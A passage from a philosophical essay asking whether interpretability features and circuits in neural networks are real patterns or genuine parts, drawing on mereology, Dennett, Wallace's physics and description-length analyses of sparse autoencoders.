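Dennett's test gives a yes or no for any one pattern, and a pattern passes whether its description saves one bit or 800. Calling a feature real in this sense therefore conveys very little unless the writer also states how much it saves, on which data and compared with what.

Two rival patterns can also both pass the test. Suñé and Martínez exclude a pattern when a simpler one carries the same information, but two patterns can both survive if each carries something the other lacks. If two dictionaries of features conflict, the test may rank them by length without showing that only the shorter one is real. This fits pattern realism, but it means the test may not identify a single correct list of features.

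Passing the test also does not make something a part of anything. Ladyman thinks the Game of Life has misled people about how parts make up wholes in science. Cells on the grid do not really act on one another, he says, because the computer running the game makes all the changes. He also points out that a glider shows up in only one kind of data, whereas scientists usually accept an object once several independent kinds of measurement agree on it. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, finds that even in physics real patterns only partly explain how objects at different scales are related. Petersen is more hopeful and builds a theory of wholes on compression, but he has to add the claim that things make up a whole when together they form a real pattern. Dennett's test does not include that claim, and his favourite comparison, the centre of gravity, is a reason not to read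 it into the test. A ring's centre of gravity is as good an abstraction as any other centre of gravity, yet it lies in the empty space in the middle and is not a part of the ring.

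## When several things make up a whole, and whether a direction can be a part

Component realists claim that features and circuits are parts of the network, not just real patterns. Two questions from mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, bear on this claim. The first is when several things make up one thing, because a circuit would have to be one thing made up of several attention heads or latents. The second is whether directions in a space behave as parts do, because a feature would have to be one of the things that make up a layer's activation.

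English speakers use "part" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) lists the handle of a mug, the left half of a cake, the first act of a play and the letter "m" in "mereology". Parts can therefore be arbitrary, temporal or abstract, so a direction could be one despite being abstract. The encyclopedia also describes a narrower use, for the components on a machine's parts list, which are available as separate units regardless of how they interact with the rest of the machine. Attention heads plausibly count as components in this sense and directions do not, but a direction might still be a part as the left half of a cake is.

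### The chariot and the Special Composition Question

*The Questions of King Milinda*, a Buddhist dialogue about two thousand years old, contains an early argument that a whole is only a name. The monk Nāgasena tells the king that "Nāgasena" is only a name and that there is no person it refers to. When the king objects, Nāgasena asks how he travelled there, and the king says he came by chariot. Nāgasena asks whether the pole is the chariot, or the axle, or the wheels, and the king says no each time. The king also denies that the chariot is all these things together, or something apart from them. Nāgasena says that he can therefore find no chariot, and that the king must have lied about coming in one. The king answers that he told the truth, because people use the word "chariot" on account of the pole, the axle, the wheels and the rest. Nāgasena agrees, and says that the same is true of his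 own name.

This is close to the label view of circuits. The king can still say true things about his chariot, but he gives up the idea that "chariot" refers to something in addition to the parts. The dialogue does not explain why people have a word for the pole and wheels together but none for the pole and the king's shoe.

In his 1990 book *Material Beings*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen turned this sort of difference into a general question, which he called the Special Composition Question: under what conditions do several things make up a further thing? On the usual definition, some things make up a whole if each of them is a part of it and every part of it overlaps at least one of them. Two things overlap if they share a part.

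Nihilists answer that several things never make up a further thing. They hold that there are particles arranged in the shape of a table but, strictly speaking, no tables. Brenner (2018), in *Science and the special composition question*, admits that composite objects appear throughout scientific theories. He replies that one can accept the theories without believing their claims about such objects, and he argues that nihilists can restate scientific claims about difficult cases such as natural selection and quantum entanglement.

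Universalists answer that any two or more things make up a further thing. If there is a table and a person called Robin, there is also a table-Robin, which has both of them as parts. Universalists don't have to explain why some collections make up something and others don't, but they have to accept a vast number of objects that nobody has ever thought of.

Most people would like an answer in between, on which a table and Robin both exist but don't together make up a further thing, a table-Robin. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysics of composition* (2018) lists one prominent proposal, that things make up a whole when they are in contact. Van Inwagen's answer, organicism, is that things make up a whole only when their activity constitutes a life, so there are cats and people but no tables or chariots. *The Bound State Answer to the Special Composition Question* (Calosi 2022)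 examines an answer from physics, that things make up a whole if they are in a common bound state, as a proton and an electron are in a hydrogen atom.

### Petersen's patternism

Petersen proposes that things make up a whole when together they form a real pattern. He calls this view patternism, and he measures patterns by Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the choice of machine. His guiding principle is that a new object exists only where there is a gain in pattern. Stated exactly, the principle is that a compressible region contains an object only if the shortest description of everything around it would refer to that region.

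Petersen derives three conditions from this. First, the things must be compressible, so a random scatter of particles makes up nothing. Second, the pattern must stop at the edge of the region. A handful of clay inside a larger lump is compressible, but the same pattern continues beyond it, so the shortest description of the lump would not include the handful. The handful becomes an object only when someone pulls it off. Third, every patterned part of the region must help describe the rest. A lump of clay and the table it sits on do not make up a whole, because a description of the clay does not shorten a description of the table.

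The last condition has a simple mathematical form. Let $K(R)$ be the length of the shortest description of what is in region $R$, let $S$ be a patterned portion of $R$, and let $R \setminus S$ be the rest. For $R$ to contain one object, it must be the case that

$$K(R \setminus S) + K(S) > K(R)$$

Suppose Robin builds a pyramid from ten identical wooden blocks. Describing a block takes 10,000 bits and giving its position takes 30. Describing all ten together takes 10,300 bits, because the description of a block is needed only once. Describing one block separately from the other nine takes 10,030 + 10,270 = 20,300 bits, so the pyramid passes easily. The blocks are objects too, since visible boundaries separate them, so the pyramid is an object with objects as parts.

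By the same reasoning, two identical coins make up a new object when they touch. Petersen reports that when he explained an early version of the theory to van Inwagen, van Inwagen pushed two quarters together and asked if he had just made a new thing. Van Inwagen found it incredible that the answer might be yes. Petersen accepts that this counts against the theory, but points out that van Inwagen does not believe that quarters exist.

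A second oddity matters more for neural networks. On Petersen's theory, whether some things make up a whole depends partly on what surrounds them. The handful of clay becomes an object when Robin pulls it off, even though it does not change internally.

### Which sets of attention heads are wholes

The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. These 144 heads form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ different sets of two or more. If universalism is true, every one of these sets makes up a whole, and so does each set together with the king's chariot. An induction circuit is then a whole, but this doesn't distinguish it from any other set of heads. A universalist who says that researchers discovered something must explain what is special about the few sets they write papers about, and the explanation must come from outside mereology.

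Nihilism rules out circuits, but it also rules out attention heads, which have weights as parts, along with networks, computers and cats. People who doubt that circuits are real usually believe in computers, so they need a different argument, one that applies to circuits in particular. A nihilist can even accept everything researchers report about a circuit by restating it as a claim about weights arranged circuit-wise.

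Organicism excludes circuits because they are not alive. Contact does not help much either, because attention heads do not touch in any ordinary sense. If heads counted as in contact whenever one could read what another wrote, each head would be in contact with all the heads in later layers, because every head reads from and adds to the residual stream.

Patternism is more promising, because it should count some sets of heads as wholes and not others. But it would have to be extended to cover circuits. Petersen limits his theory to things that occupy a connected region of space at a single moment, and he suspects that scattered objects and objects with a function need an account that includes time. The heads in a circuit may be many layers apart, they act one after another, and researchers identify them by what they do. Petersen hopes to cover such cases by treating time as another dimension,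 but he has not worked this out.

An induction head shows how the theory might apply. In the example of the cat on the mat, a head in an earlier layer adds to each word some information about the word before it. The induction head, in a later layer, can then attend to the word marked as following the first "cat", which is "sat". If we record what both heads do on a large amount of text, we need fewer bits to describe where the induction head attends once we have described the earlier head's output. The two heads therefore have a shorter description together than separately, as Petersen's inequality requires.

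Unfortunately, almost any two attention heads would pass this test and so count as a whole. All the heads in a network process the same text, so a record of one nearly always contains some information about another. Two unrelated heads might both behave differently on French and on English, which is enough to save a few bits. Any saving, however small, satisfies Petersen's inequality, and he regards this sharp cutoff as an advantage over theories that make existence vague.

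The requirement that a pattern stop at the object's edge helps decide which groups of heads count as objects. If two heads share only a response to the language of the text, and all the other heads share it too, then the pattern extends to the whole network and the pair is like the handful of clay. The link between the induction head and the earlier head is more specific. But many networks contain several induction heads, and two heads from a larger matching group would be like two blocks in the middle of a pyramid. Petersen does not count those two blocks as an object, though the whole group of heads might be one.

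According to patternism, a circuit is a whole if the shortest description of everything the network does would refer to it, roughly as a well-written program contains a subroutine. Nobody can calculate the shortest description, but researchers can compare descriptions that mention the circuit with ones that do not. Patternism implies that the same heads with the same weights could make up a whole in one network and not in another, depending on what the other heads do. A component realist might find that hard to accept, since a valve is still one object after someone installs it in a different engine.

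Petersen leaves open how to count objects when two patterns cover exactly the same things. A ball of clay has the pattern of clay and the pattern of a sphere, and one can say either that two objects are in the same place or that one object has two properties. The same question is likely to arise with circuits. If the same set of heads carries out two different tasks, patternism does not determine whether the network contains one circuit or two.

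### Three lines in a plane

Directions raise a different, geometric problem. A feature direction defines a line through the origin of activation space, and each point on the line is an activation that contains only that feature, at some strength. Two such lines span a plane, which contains every sum of a vector on one line and a vector on the other. Such lines and planes, and their higher-dimensional counterparts, are called subspaces.

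The obvious way to treat directions as parts is to count one subspace as part of another if it lies entirely inside it, and to count the plane spanned by two lines as their sum. This agrees with the most basic principles of mereology listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: everything is part of itself, a part of a part is part of the whole, and no two distinct things are parts of each other.

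Every subspace contains the zero point, so if sharing it counted as overlapping, every subspace would overlap every other. According to the encyclopedia, a standard remedy for theories with such a "null item" is to ignore it when deciding what overlaps. Two subspaces then overlap only if they share something besides zero.

In classical mereology, whatever overlaps a sum overlaps at least one of the things summed. If a suit is a jacket plus a pair of trousers, a stain on the suit has to be on the jacket or on the trousers. Using $\circ$ for overlap, the rule is

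$$z \circ (x + y) \;\Rightarrow\; z \circ x \;\text{ or }\; z \circ y$$

Directions break this rule. Take the three arrows that store three features in two dimensions, $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and $w_3 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. They add up to zero, so

$$w_3 = -w_1 - w_2$$

The third line therefore lies in the plane that the first two span, so it overlaps that plane. But it meets each of the other two lines only at zero, because different lines through zero cannot meet anywhere else. A stain on a suit, by contrast, has to be on the jacket or the trousers.

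The failure occurs in any layer with superposition, because when a layer has more feature directions than dimensions, at least one of the directions must lie in the span of the others. If spans are wholes, that feature is part of a whole that the other features make up, although it has nothing in common with any of them.

The plane does count as a sum under the weakest of the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which the sum of two things is the smallest thing that contains both. The encyclopedia illustrates the weakness of this definition with a diagram structured like the three lines, in which the smallest thing that contains $x$ and $y$ also contains a third item separate from both. It comments that this container hardly qualifies as a sum of $x$ and $y$.

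The rule about overlap holds if we take the sum of two lines to be only the two lines, without the rest of the plane, because the third line is then outside the sum. But adding a vector on one line to a vector on the other gives a point on neither, so this sum leaves out every activation in which both features are present, which makes it of little use in describing a network.

### One plane and endlessly many pairs

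The same plane is also the span of any other two different lines through zero. Consider the activation vector $(3, 1)$. It can be split in many ways, including these:

$$(3,1) = 3\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1)$$
$$(3,1) = 2\,(1,1) + 1\,(1,-1)$$
$$(3,1) = 2\,(1,0) + 1\,(1,1)$$

Each of these is correct arithmetic. The direction $(1,0)$ has strength 3 in the first and strength 2 in the last, so even the amount of one direction in the vector depends on which other direction it is paired with.

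If an ordinary whole consists of two things that have no smaller parts, it contains no other partless things, so anyone who takes it apart ends up with the same two. Among subspaces, lines count as having no smaller parts, because the only smaller subspace inside a line is the zero point. But a plane contains infinitely many lines, and any two of them span it, so the plane does not determine which two lines are its parts.

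This also makes it less clear what it means to remove a feature. Suppose the layer holds $w_1$, meaning that the first feature is present at strength 1 and the others are absent. A researcher who wants to remove the second feature might delete whatever extends along its direction. The dot product of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the result is

$$w_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_2 = \left(\tfrac{3}{4},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{4}\right)$$

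The read-out for the first feature is now 0.75 instead of 1. In trying to remove a feature that was absent, the researcher has weakened another by a quarter. They could avoid this by first working out how much of each feature is present and subtracting only that amount, which is zero for the second feature. But this requires a list of the features, which the activation alone does not provide.

### Neurons as a privileged basis

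A basis is a set of directions that gives every vector exactly one set of strengths. In the plane, any two different lines form one. If one basis had a special role in the network, a researcher could count the directions in that basis as parts and ignore the mixtures. The line through $(1,1)$ would then not be a part of the plane, so it could not break the rule about overlap. Subspaces spanned by axes of a fixed basis obey all the laws of classical mereology, because they behave like sets of axes.

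Some parts of a network do favour a basis. In an MLP, the non-linear function acts on each neuron's value separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. For example, ReLU turns the vector $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the space by 45 degrees anticlockwise, the vector becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$. ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating it back gives $(1,-1)$. The results differ, so rotating an MLP's neurons changes what the network does. Elhage and colleagues call a basis that the architecture singles out a privileged basis.

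This gives a component realist genuine parts, but polysemantic neurons are not the parts that interpretability researchers want. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trouble with attention heads, which also respond to unrelated things, and with layers, since some representations may extend over several of them. The residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues found the bridge latent, has no privileged basis, because an engineer can rotate it and adjust the weights to match. Researchers have therefore sometimes found features where the architecture provides no basis.

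### Choosing a basis by sparsity

The activations may favour certain directions even when the architecture does not. Suppose a researcher records four activations, $(3,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(5,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each takes one non-zero number to write down using the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, for a total of four, but two using $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, for a total of eight. If most activations lie along two particular lines, choosing the directions that need the fewest non-zero numbers will pick out those lines. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on this idea.

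This is a good reply to the charge that the choice of lines is arbitrary, because the researcher did not decide where the activations would fall. But it changes the subject of the claim. The reason to choose one pair of lines over another comes from how activations are distributed over many inputs, not from any single activation, so a feature is partly a fact about the collection of texts on which someone ran the network. This makes a feature unlike a valve, which is part of an engine whether or not anyone has driven the car.

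Superposition adds a difficulty, since a dictionary with more directions than dimensions is not a basis and does not give each vector a unique set of strengths. With the three arrows,

$$(1,0) = w_1 = 2w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 3w_1 + 2w_2 + 2w_3$$

and so on without end. A layer that holds $(1,0)$ might contain the first feature alone, or all three features at strengths 2, 1 and 1. These are the same activation, and the rest of the network, which receives only the activation, cannot treat them differently. Sparsity selects the first reading because it uses one feature. That is probably the right choice if features rarely occur together, but it is an inference about what is likely. Nobody could read it off the vector.

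Someone who holds that features are parts could say that the relevant whole is the list of active latents, not the vector. Lists do obey classical mereology. A list that contains only latents 1 and 2 does not overlap a list that contains only latent 3, wherever the three directions point. But this makes latents parts of the SAE's description of an activation, and showing that they are parts of the network requires a further argument.

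Sharkey and colleagues also question whether optimizing for sparsity yields the units people want. They discuss "feature absorption", in which a latent for words that begin with "e" fails to activate on "elephant". The dictionary has a separate latent for "elephant", and it is sparser for that latent to carry the first-letter information too. The "e" latent then has an exception that spelling doesn't explain. They also observe that a dictionary made ever larger and sparser would end up with one latent for each recorded activation, which would describe every activation with a single number and explain nothing.

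### Features as properties of a state

A third reply is that features can be real without being parts. An aeroplane flying north-east at 500 kilometres an hour is moving north at about 354 kilometres an hour. Its northward speed is real, and it determines when the plane will cross a given line of latitude. But the northward speed is not a part of the plane, or even a part of its motion in the way that take-off is part of a flight. The same motion can be described by its speeds along north and east or along north-east and north-west, and there is no reason to treat either pair of speeds as what the motion truly consists of.

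A feature could be a property of this sort. The presence of the bridge feature would mean that the layer's state extends a certain distance in a certain direction. The rule about overlap would then not apply, because it is a rule about parts. The third arrow would cause no trouble either, since an object moving north and east is also moving north-east, and these are not three things inside it.

Williams and colleagues allow this reading. On their definition, the vehicle of a representation can be an aspect of the network's activity, which does not have to be a component of anything. Component realists who adopt this reading can still claim that a feature has its own causal role, because properties can make a difference to what happens, but they must drop their original claim that a feature is a part. They can keep both claims about a circuit if its nodes are attention heads. If the nodes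 are features, the circuit is an arrangement of properties, and it is hard to see how the Special Composition Question applies to it.

### Why decomposition remains an open problem

Sharkey and colleagues describe decomposing a network, or carving it "at its joints", as a central unsolved problem. They argue that existing methods do not do this. Older statistical methods for finding directions, such as principal component analysis, cannot find more directions than there are dimensions, so they cannot recover features in superposition. Methods based on sparse dictionaries can, but the latents they find depend on the training data. For example, SAEs trained on general text usually lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on conversations with users have them.

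The latents also do not add up to the whole. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power. In GPT-2, reconstructions from SAEs trained on data for one task lowered performance by 10%, and those from SAEs trained on the full range of text lowered it by 40%. Some researchers add an "error node" that contains whatever the latents miss. This makes the sum complete, but the error node itself has not been broken down into parts. Much of the error can be predicted from the original activation by a linear formula, so it is not just noise.

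Sharkey and colleagues attribute these difficulties to a lack of theory. They say that features have no satisfying formal definition, and that it is unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful. They also object that dictionaries split up activations, while researchers ultimately want to understand the mechanisms in the weights that produce those activations. Most of this still assumes that networks have natural divisions to find. Sharkey and colleagues hope that better theory, perhaps a theory of why networks perform well on new inputs, will show where those divisions are.

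Williams and colleagues think the problem may be open because researchers expect too much of a solution. They compare interpretability to the life sciences, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. One neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger mechanism, while another can explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the only correct one. On this view, feature splitting looks like a failure only if we assume that one of the two dictionaries must be the true one.

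The comparison with biology fits some disagreements between dictionaries better than others. Ion channels are parts of neurons, and neurons are parts of brains, so the levels fit inside one another. If a broad latent for dogs splits into latents for different breeds, the two dictionaries may be related in the same way. But two dictionaries for the same layer could also cut across each other, so that neither is a finer version of the other, as with the pair $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the pair $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Williams and colleagues allow for models that cut across each other, and would choose between them by their usefulness. Usefulness is a reasonable way to choose between tools, but people don't normally use it to decide what the parts of an engine are.

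### Fluids, atoms and patterns that are not sums

Fluid dynamics is a long-standing example in physics of a higher-level description that works although its objects are not obviously sums of lower-level ones. Wallace asks what is in a sealed box of water a few centimetres across. One description is that it contains about $10^{24}$ molecules, each fully described by three numbers for position and three for velocity. Another is that it contains a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly from place to place. The Navier–Stokes equation describes how the fluid moves, and it contains no terms for molecules. Wallace considers three accounts of how the fluid relates to the molecules, and rejects them all in favour of a fourth.

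The first is disunity, on which each theory is right in its own domain and neither is more fundamental. Wallace finds this implausible for fluids because physicists have largely derived the fluid theory from the molecular one. They can calculate properties such as viscosity from how molecules interact, and the results match measurements. He thinks this mathematical connection would be inexplicable if the things the two theories describe were unrelated.

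The second is composition, the view that the fluid is the sum of the molecules. Wallace points out that a sum of molecules is a set of separate specks in empty space, while the fluid in the theory is smooth and has no gaps. The derivations also don't use sums of molecules. In the clearest ones he knows, physicists identify the fluid with some of the lowest-frequency Fourier modes of the particle distribution. A Fourier mode is a wave-like variation across the entire box, and its strength is a weighted sum over all the particles. Each mode is a different mixture of the same particles, just as each direction in activation space is a different mixture of the same neurons or coordinates.

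The idea that things are made up of parts works less well in other areas of physics. Wallace places the claim that a proton consists of three quarks somewhere between a forgivable simplification and a story for children. A wave is better described as a moving disturbance in the water it passes through, and does not consist of that water.

On the third account, instrumentalism, only molecules exist, and "fluid" is a convenient way of talking about them. This corresponds to the label view. Wallace replies that it is hard to stop at molecules, because they are not fundamental either. They depend on electrons and nuclei, which depend on quantum fields, and physicists expect even the best current theory of those fields to approximate a deeper one. An instrumentalist about everything above the bottom level would have to say that no object in any well-tested theory exists, and that the scientists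 who tested those theories don't exist either. A defender of the label view could avoid this by being an instrumentalist only about features, but would then need to explain why features should be treated differently from fluids.

Wallace thinks the fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of the molecules, and that it is real because a theory that includes it explains and predicts so much. A pattern can be present in the properties and quantities of lower-level objects without consisting of those objects. Wallace accepts that a fluid is "sorta" made up of molecules, since its mass is the sum of theirs, but he thinks that anyone who wants the exact relation should look at the mathematics.

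If Wallace is right about fluids, failing the overlap rule does not count against the reality of features. It shows only that they are not parts that add up to the activation. A pattern realist could still hold that a feature is a pattern in a layer's numbers, as real as a fluid, without having to say which lines truly make up the plane.

Wallace's argument provides no evidence that features are like fluids. Physicists can predict how a fluid will move from its density, pressure and temperature, without tracking the molecules. The equivalent for a network would be to predict the features in one layer from those in earlier layers, without using the full activations. The losses in GPT-4 and GPT-2 suggest that the dictionaries in those tests left out too much for this to work well. No one has derived a general theory of features from the weights of a large model the way physicists derived fluid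 dynamics.

Wallace is also less satisfied with real patterns than this summary may suggest. He asks what it adds to call a pattern real, given that even a useless pattern is there in the data. If it adds only that the pattern is useful, he worries that this is instrumentalism under another name. He therefore gives priority to a theory's mathematics and treats the choice of objects and properties as a matter of finding good words to describe it. For example, one can say that density is basic and mass is the sum of density over a region, or that mass is basic and density is the ratio of mass to volume in ever smaller regions. These are different claims about what exists, but the equations are the same, and physicists do not care which claim is true.

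Some disputes about features may be only about wording. One person might call a feature a thing with a direction, while another calls it a property of the layer's state. If they agree on the vector, on how the strength is calculated and on what happens when someone changes it, then on Wallace's view they are describing the same mathematics in different words. Two people who use different dictionaries for the same layer differ in more than wording, because their dictionaries can leave different errors and lead to different predictions.

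## Whether features shorten the description of a network

If features are real patterns, a description of the network in terms of them should be shorter than a plain record of its numbers. Testing this for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) means counting the bits each description needs.

By Dennett's test, an SAE's latents describe a real pattern in a layer's activations on a long text if sending the activations using the latents takes fewer bits than sending every number. Using the latents means sending the SAE's dictionary once, then sending each token's active latents, their strengths, and corrections for the SAE's errors.

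### The price of a dictionary

Suppose that $k$ latents from a dictionary of $m$ are active on a token. Naming one of them takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and giving its strength takes $s$ bits. If the corrections take $E$ bits, and the dictionary takes $C$ bits in total and serves $N$ tokens, the cost per token is

$$L = k\,(\log_2 m + s) + E + \frac{C}{N}$$

Sending a layer of 768 numbers directly, at 8 bits each, takes 6,144 bits per token. An SAE with 16,384 latents, of which 50 are active on each token, needs 14 bits to identify each active latent and 8 for its strength, so the list takes 1,100 bits per token. Each dictionary entry is a direction with 768 numbers, so the whole dictionary takes about 101 million bits, or 101 bits per token if it is used for a million tokens. The table also includes an SAE with 1,048,576 latents, on the assumption that 50 are active there too and that every description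 leaves the same error.

| Description | Numbers sent per token, in bits | Share of the dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain record | 6,144 | 0 | 6,144 |
| 16,384 latents | 1,100 | 101 | 1,201 |
| 1,048,576 latents | 1,400 | 6,442 | 7,842 |

The small dictionary cuts the description to a fifth of the plain record's length, while the large one makes it longer than the plain record. Over ten million tokens, the large dictionary would also shorten the description, to about 2,040 bits per token, but the small one would still give a shorter description. However long the text, the large dictionary gives the shorter description of the two only if it leaves smaller errors or needs 39 active latents instead of 50.

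### Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey on GPT-2 and handwritten digits

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how few active latents it needs for a given accuracy. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) argues that they should count bits instead, because sparsity alone favours ever larger dictionaries. Its main example is an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active per token. Listing the active latents and their strengths, at 7 bits per strength, takes 1,405 bits, against 5,376 for recording the activations directly. The paper also considers an extreme case, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens and exactly one active at a time. It reports a description length of 13,993 bits for this case, although its own formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are above 1,405, and nobody could send a dictionary with an entry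 for every possible text.

Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair, because this SAE accounts for only 93% of the variance in the activations. A rough calculation suggests that it is very unfair. If the errors are bell-shaped and spread evenly over the layer's coordinates, and the SAE accounts for a share $R^2$ of the variance, then correcting a coordinate takes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

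fewer bits than sending it from scratch. At 93% this is 1.92 bits, or 1,473 bits over 768 coordinates. The list of latents costs 1,405, so a sender who has to match the precision of the plain record saves only about 70 bits out of 5,376, before paying for the dictionary. A better code would save some 300 more, since the order in which the sender names the 65 latents doesn't matter. Real activations are not spread so evenly, and the true figures could differ a good deal. But most of the apparent saving seems to come from tolerating errors.

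A pattern realist can answer that nobody needs the exact activations, just as one of Dennett's senders might report only that a frame is bar code with 25% noise. The realist then has to say how much error is acceptable, and how much the features shorten the description depends heavily on that answer.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. With a very large dictionary and few active latents, the latents looked like whole digits from the training set. With a small dictionary and many active latents, they looked like specks and smudges. The SAE that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes, which can occur in several different digits. This is encouraging because the SAE was trained without any information about strokes.

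Counting bits can also limit feature splitting. Suppose two properties are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. A dictionary with one latent for each property has 0.20 latents active on average. Adding a third latent that replaces the other two when both properties are present lowers the average to 0.19, so sparsity favours the third latent. But if the sender encodes each latent separately, saying which are active takes 0.938 bits with two latents and 0.954 with three. The third latent does shorten the description when the properties usually occur together. If each is still present on 10% of inputs but both are present on 9%, the description takes 0.598 bits with three latents and still takes 0.938 with two.

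A short description can still be unreadable, as a zip file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition that Dennett's test lacks, which they call independent additivity. People must be able to understand each latent by itself, and an explanation of several active latents must be the sum of the separate explanations.

### Why the best dictionary may mix concepts

The SAE that compresses best may be one that people find hard to interpret. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, studied artificial activations that are sums of known concept directions, all of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose two concepts are present, giving the activation $v_1 + v_2$, and the SAE may use only one latent. A latent along $v_1 + v_2$ can reconstruct the activation exactly, while a latent along $v_1$ leaves all of $v_2$ as error. If the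 two concepts occur together often enough, the SAE that compresses best uses the mixed latent.

Mencattini and colleagues proved that, in this setting, a dictionary with one concept per latent removes exactly one unit of squared error for each active latent, so it can never get the extra reduction that combining concepts in a latent can bring. In one experiment, a small SAE started with nearly pure latents, and training mixed them because that lowered the error. They conclude that mixed latents are a predictable response to which concepts occur together in the data, and that new SAE designs have to account for this. They also used their theory to test common measures of how interpretable a latent is. None clearly passed on SAEs for real language models, and asking a language model to explain the latents did worse than much simpler measures.

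All this assumes that there is a true list of concepts to mix. A pattern realist could reject that assumption and say that if two concepts nearly always occur together, their combination is itself a good pattern. But they would then have to accept that the latents which compress best may not be the ones with tidy labels like "Golden Gate Bridge". Anyone who hopes compression will reveal the variables the network itself uses has a bigger problem, because the dictionary that compresses best might merge two concepts that the network uses separately.

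### What the errors contain

Because much of an SAE's error is predictable, the dictionary can describe a real pattern and still miss others. A researcher can ignore the error, as Jones does in Dennett's example when he bets on the simple bar code, or look for order in it, as Brown does.

The size of the error is a poor guide to how much it matters. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gradually degraded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels, and tested how well simple read-outs could still do three tasks. Recognising what was in the picture and marking out its regions hardly suffered until a fifth of the variance was gone, but estimating depth needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. An error of 15% would therefore do little harm to recognition but would matter for estimating depth.

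*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the layer and the SAE as solutions to two separate compression problems. The layer has limited room and should keep whatever the network needs to produce a good output, while the SAE should keep whatever it needs to rebuild the layer's activations. A small component of the activation may be crucial for the output, but the SAE can lose it and still score almost as well on reconstruction. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did so much worse with an SAE's reconstructions.

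### Circles, curves and blocks of directions

An SAE describes everything with single directions, but some properties seem to vary along a curve. For example, a network might place the seven days of the week around a circle, or the number of characters so far in a line of text along a curve. Fel and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2024) and Gurnee and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that networks contain curved structures.

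A dictionary can describe the days of the week with seven latents, one for each day, or with a single plane in which two coordinates give the day's position on a circle. If naming a latent or a plane takes 14 bits and each number takes 8, each mention of a day takes 22 bits with latents and 30 with the plane. The latents need seven dictionary entries instead of two, which adds 30,720 bits. After 3,840 mentions of a day, the latents give the shorter description.

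But this assumes that the activations always fall exactly on the seven points. If they are spread evenly around the circle, the nearest of seven latents leaves about 6% of the variance unexplained on average, and reducing this to 1% takes 18 latents. The sender then has to transmit either corrections or a larger dictionary, neither of which is necessary when using the plane. Which description is shorter therefore depends on whether the activations are spread around the circle or cluster at a few points on it.

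Fel and colleagues built tools they call block-sparse featurizers, whose dictionaries contain small groups of directions instead of single ones. Grouping shortens the description mainly because it takes fewer bits to identify which directions are active. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 directions and 48 are active. If any 48 can be active, identifying them takes about 469 bits. If the directions come in 4,096 blocks of four, and 12 whole blocks are active, identifying the blocks takes about 115 bits. Both descriptions must also include the 48 coordinates.

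Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions on DINOv3 for every dictionary size and sparsity level they tried, after allowing for the dictionary and for errors of up to 20%. The best blocks had two to four dimensions. Even when blocks could have 16 dimensions, the average block used about three. They also tested the method on artificial data made by adding up points from circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of each shape's variance, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53%. They generated these data according to their own hypothesis about how networks represent things, so this result shows that the method works if that hypothesis is right.

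Blocks also avoid a problem with treating directions as parts, since many different pairs of directions span the same plane. Fel and colleagues treat the whole subspace as the unit and the choice of axes inside it as arbitrary.

The most striking example is from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with a well-known family of neurons that each detect curves at certain orientations. SAE latents fill some of the gaps between the neurons, but each latent covers only a limited range of orientations, whereas one block covers them all. Most of the variance within the block follows three waves, which repeat every 360°, 180° and 120° as the curve turns. Some of the curve neurons read the wave that repeats every 180°, which helps to explain why they respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

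Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate latents are an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. This is convincing for the latents, but the network's own neurons also divide the circle into slices, and they are real components that the non-linear function treats separately. One block may be the shortest description of what the layer represents, but a full account of how the next layer uses it still has to include the slices.

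### Three accounts of modular addition

Even an excellent feature may not be a unit of the network's calculation. Modular addition is addition on a clock, so that on a twelve-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers trained a small network to do it and found that the network represents each number as an angle, by means of sines and cosines. These are about as good as features get, since there are few of them and they predict what the network will do. To add two angles, the network can use the identity

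$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

This involves multiplying features together, which a weighted sum cannot do, so the work has to happen in the MLP.

The researchers first showed that the MLP multiplies by checking every possible input. They were right, but this amounted to a table of results and didn't explain how the neurons produced them. One of the researchers later proposed that the MLP relies on another identity,

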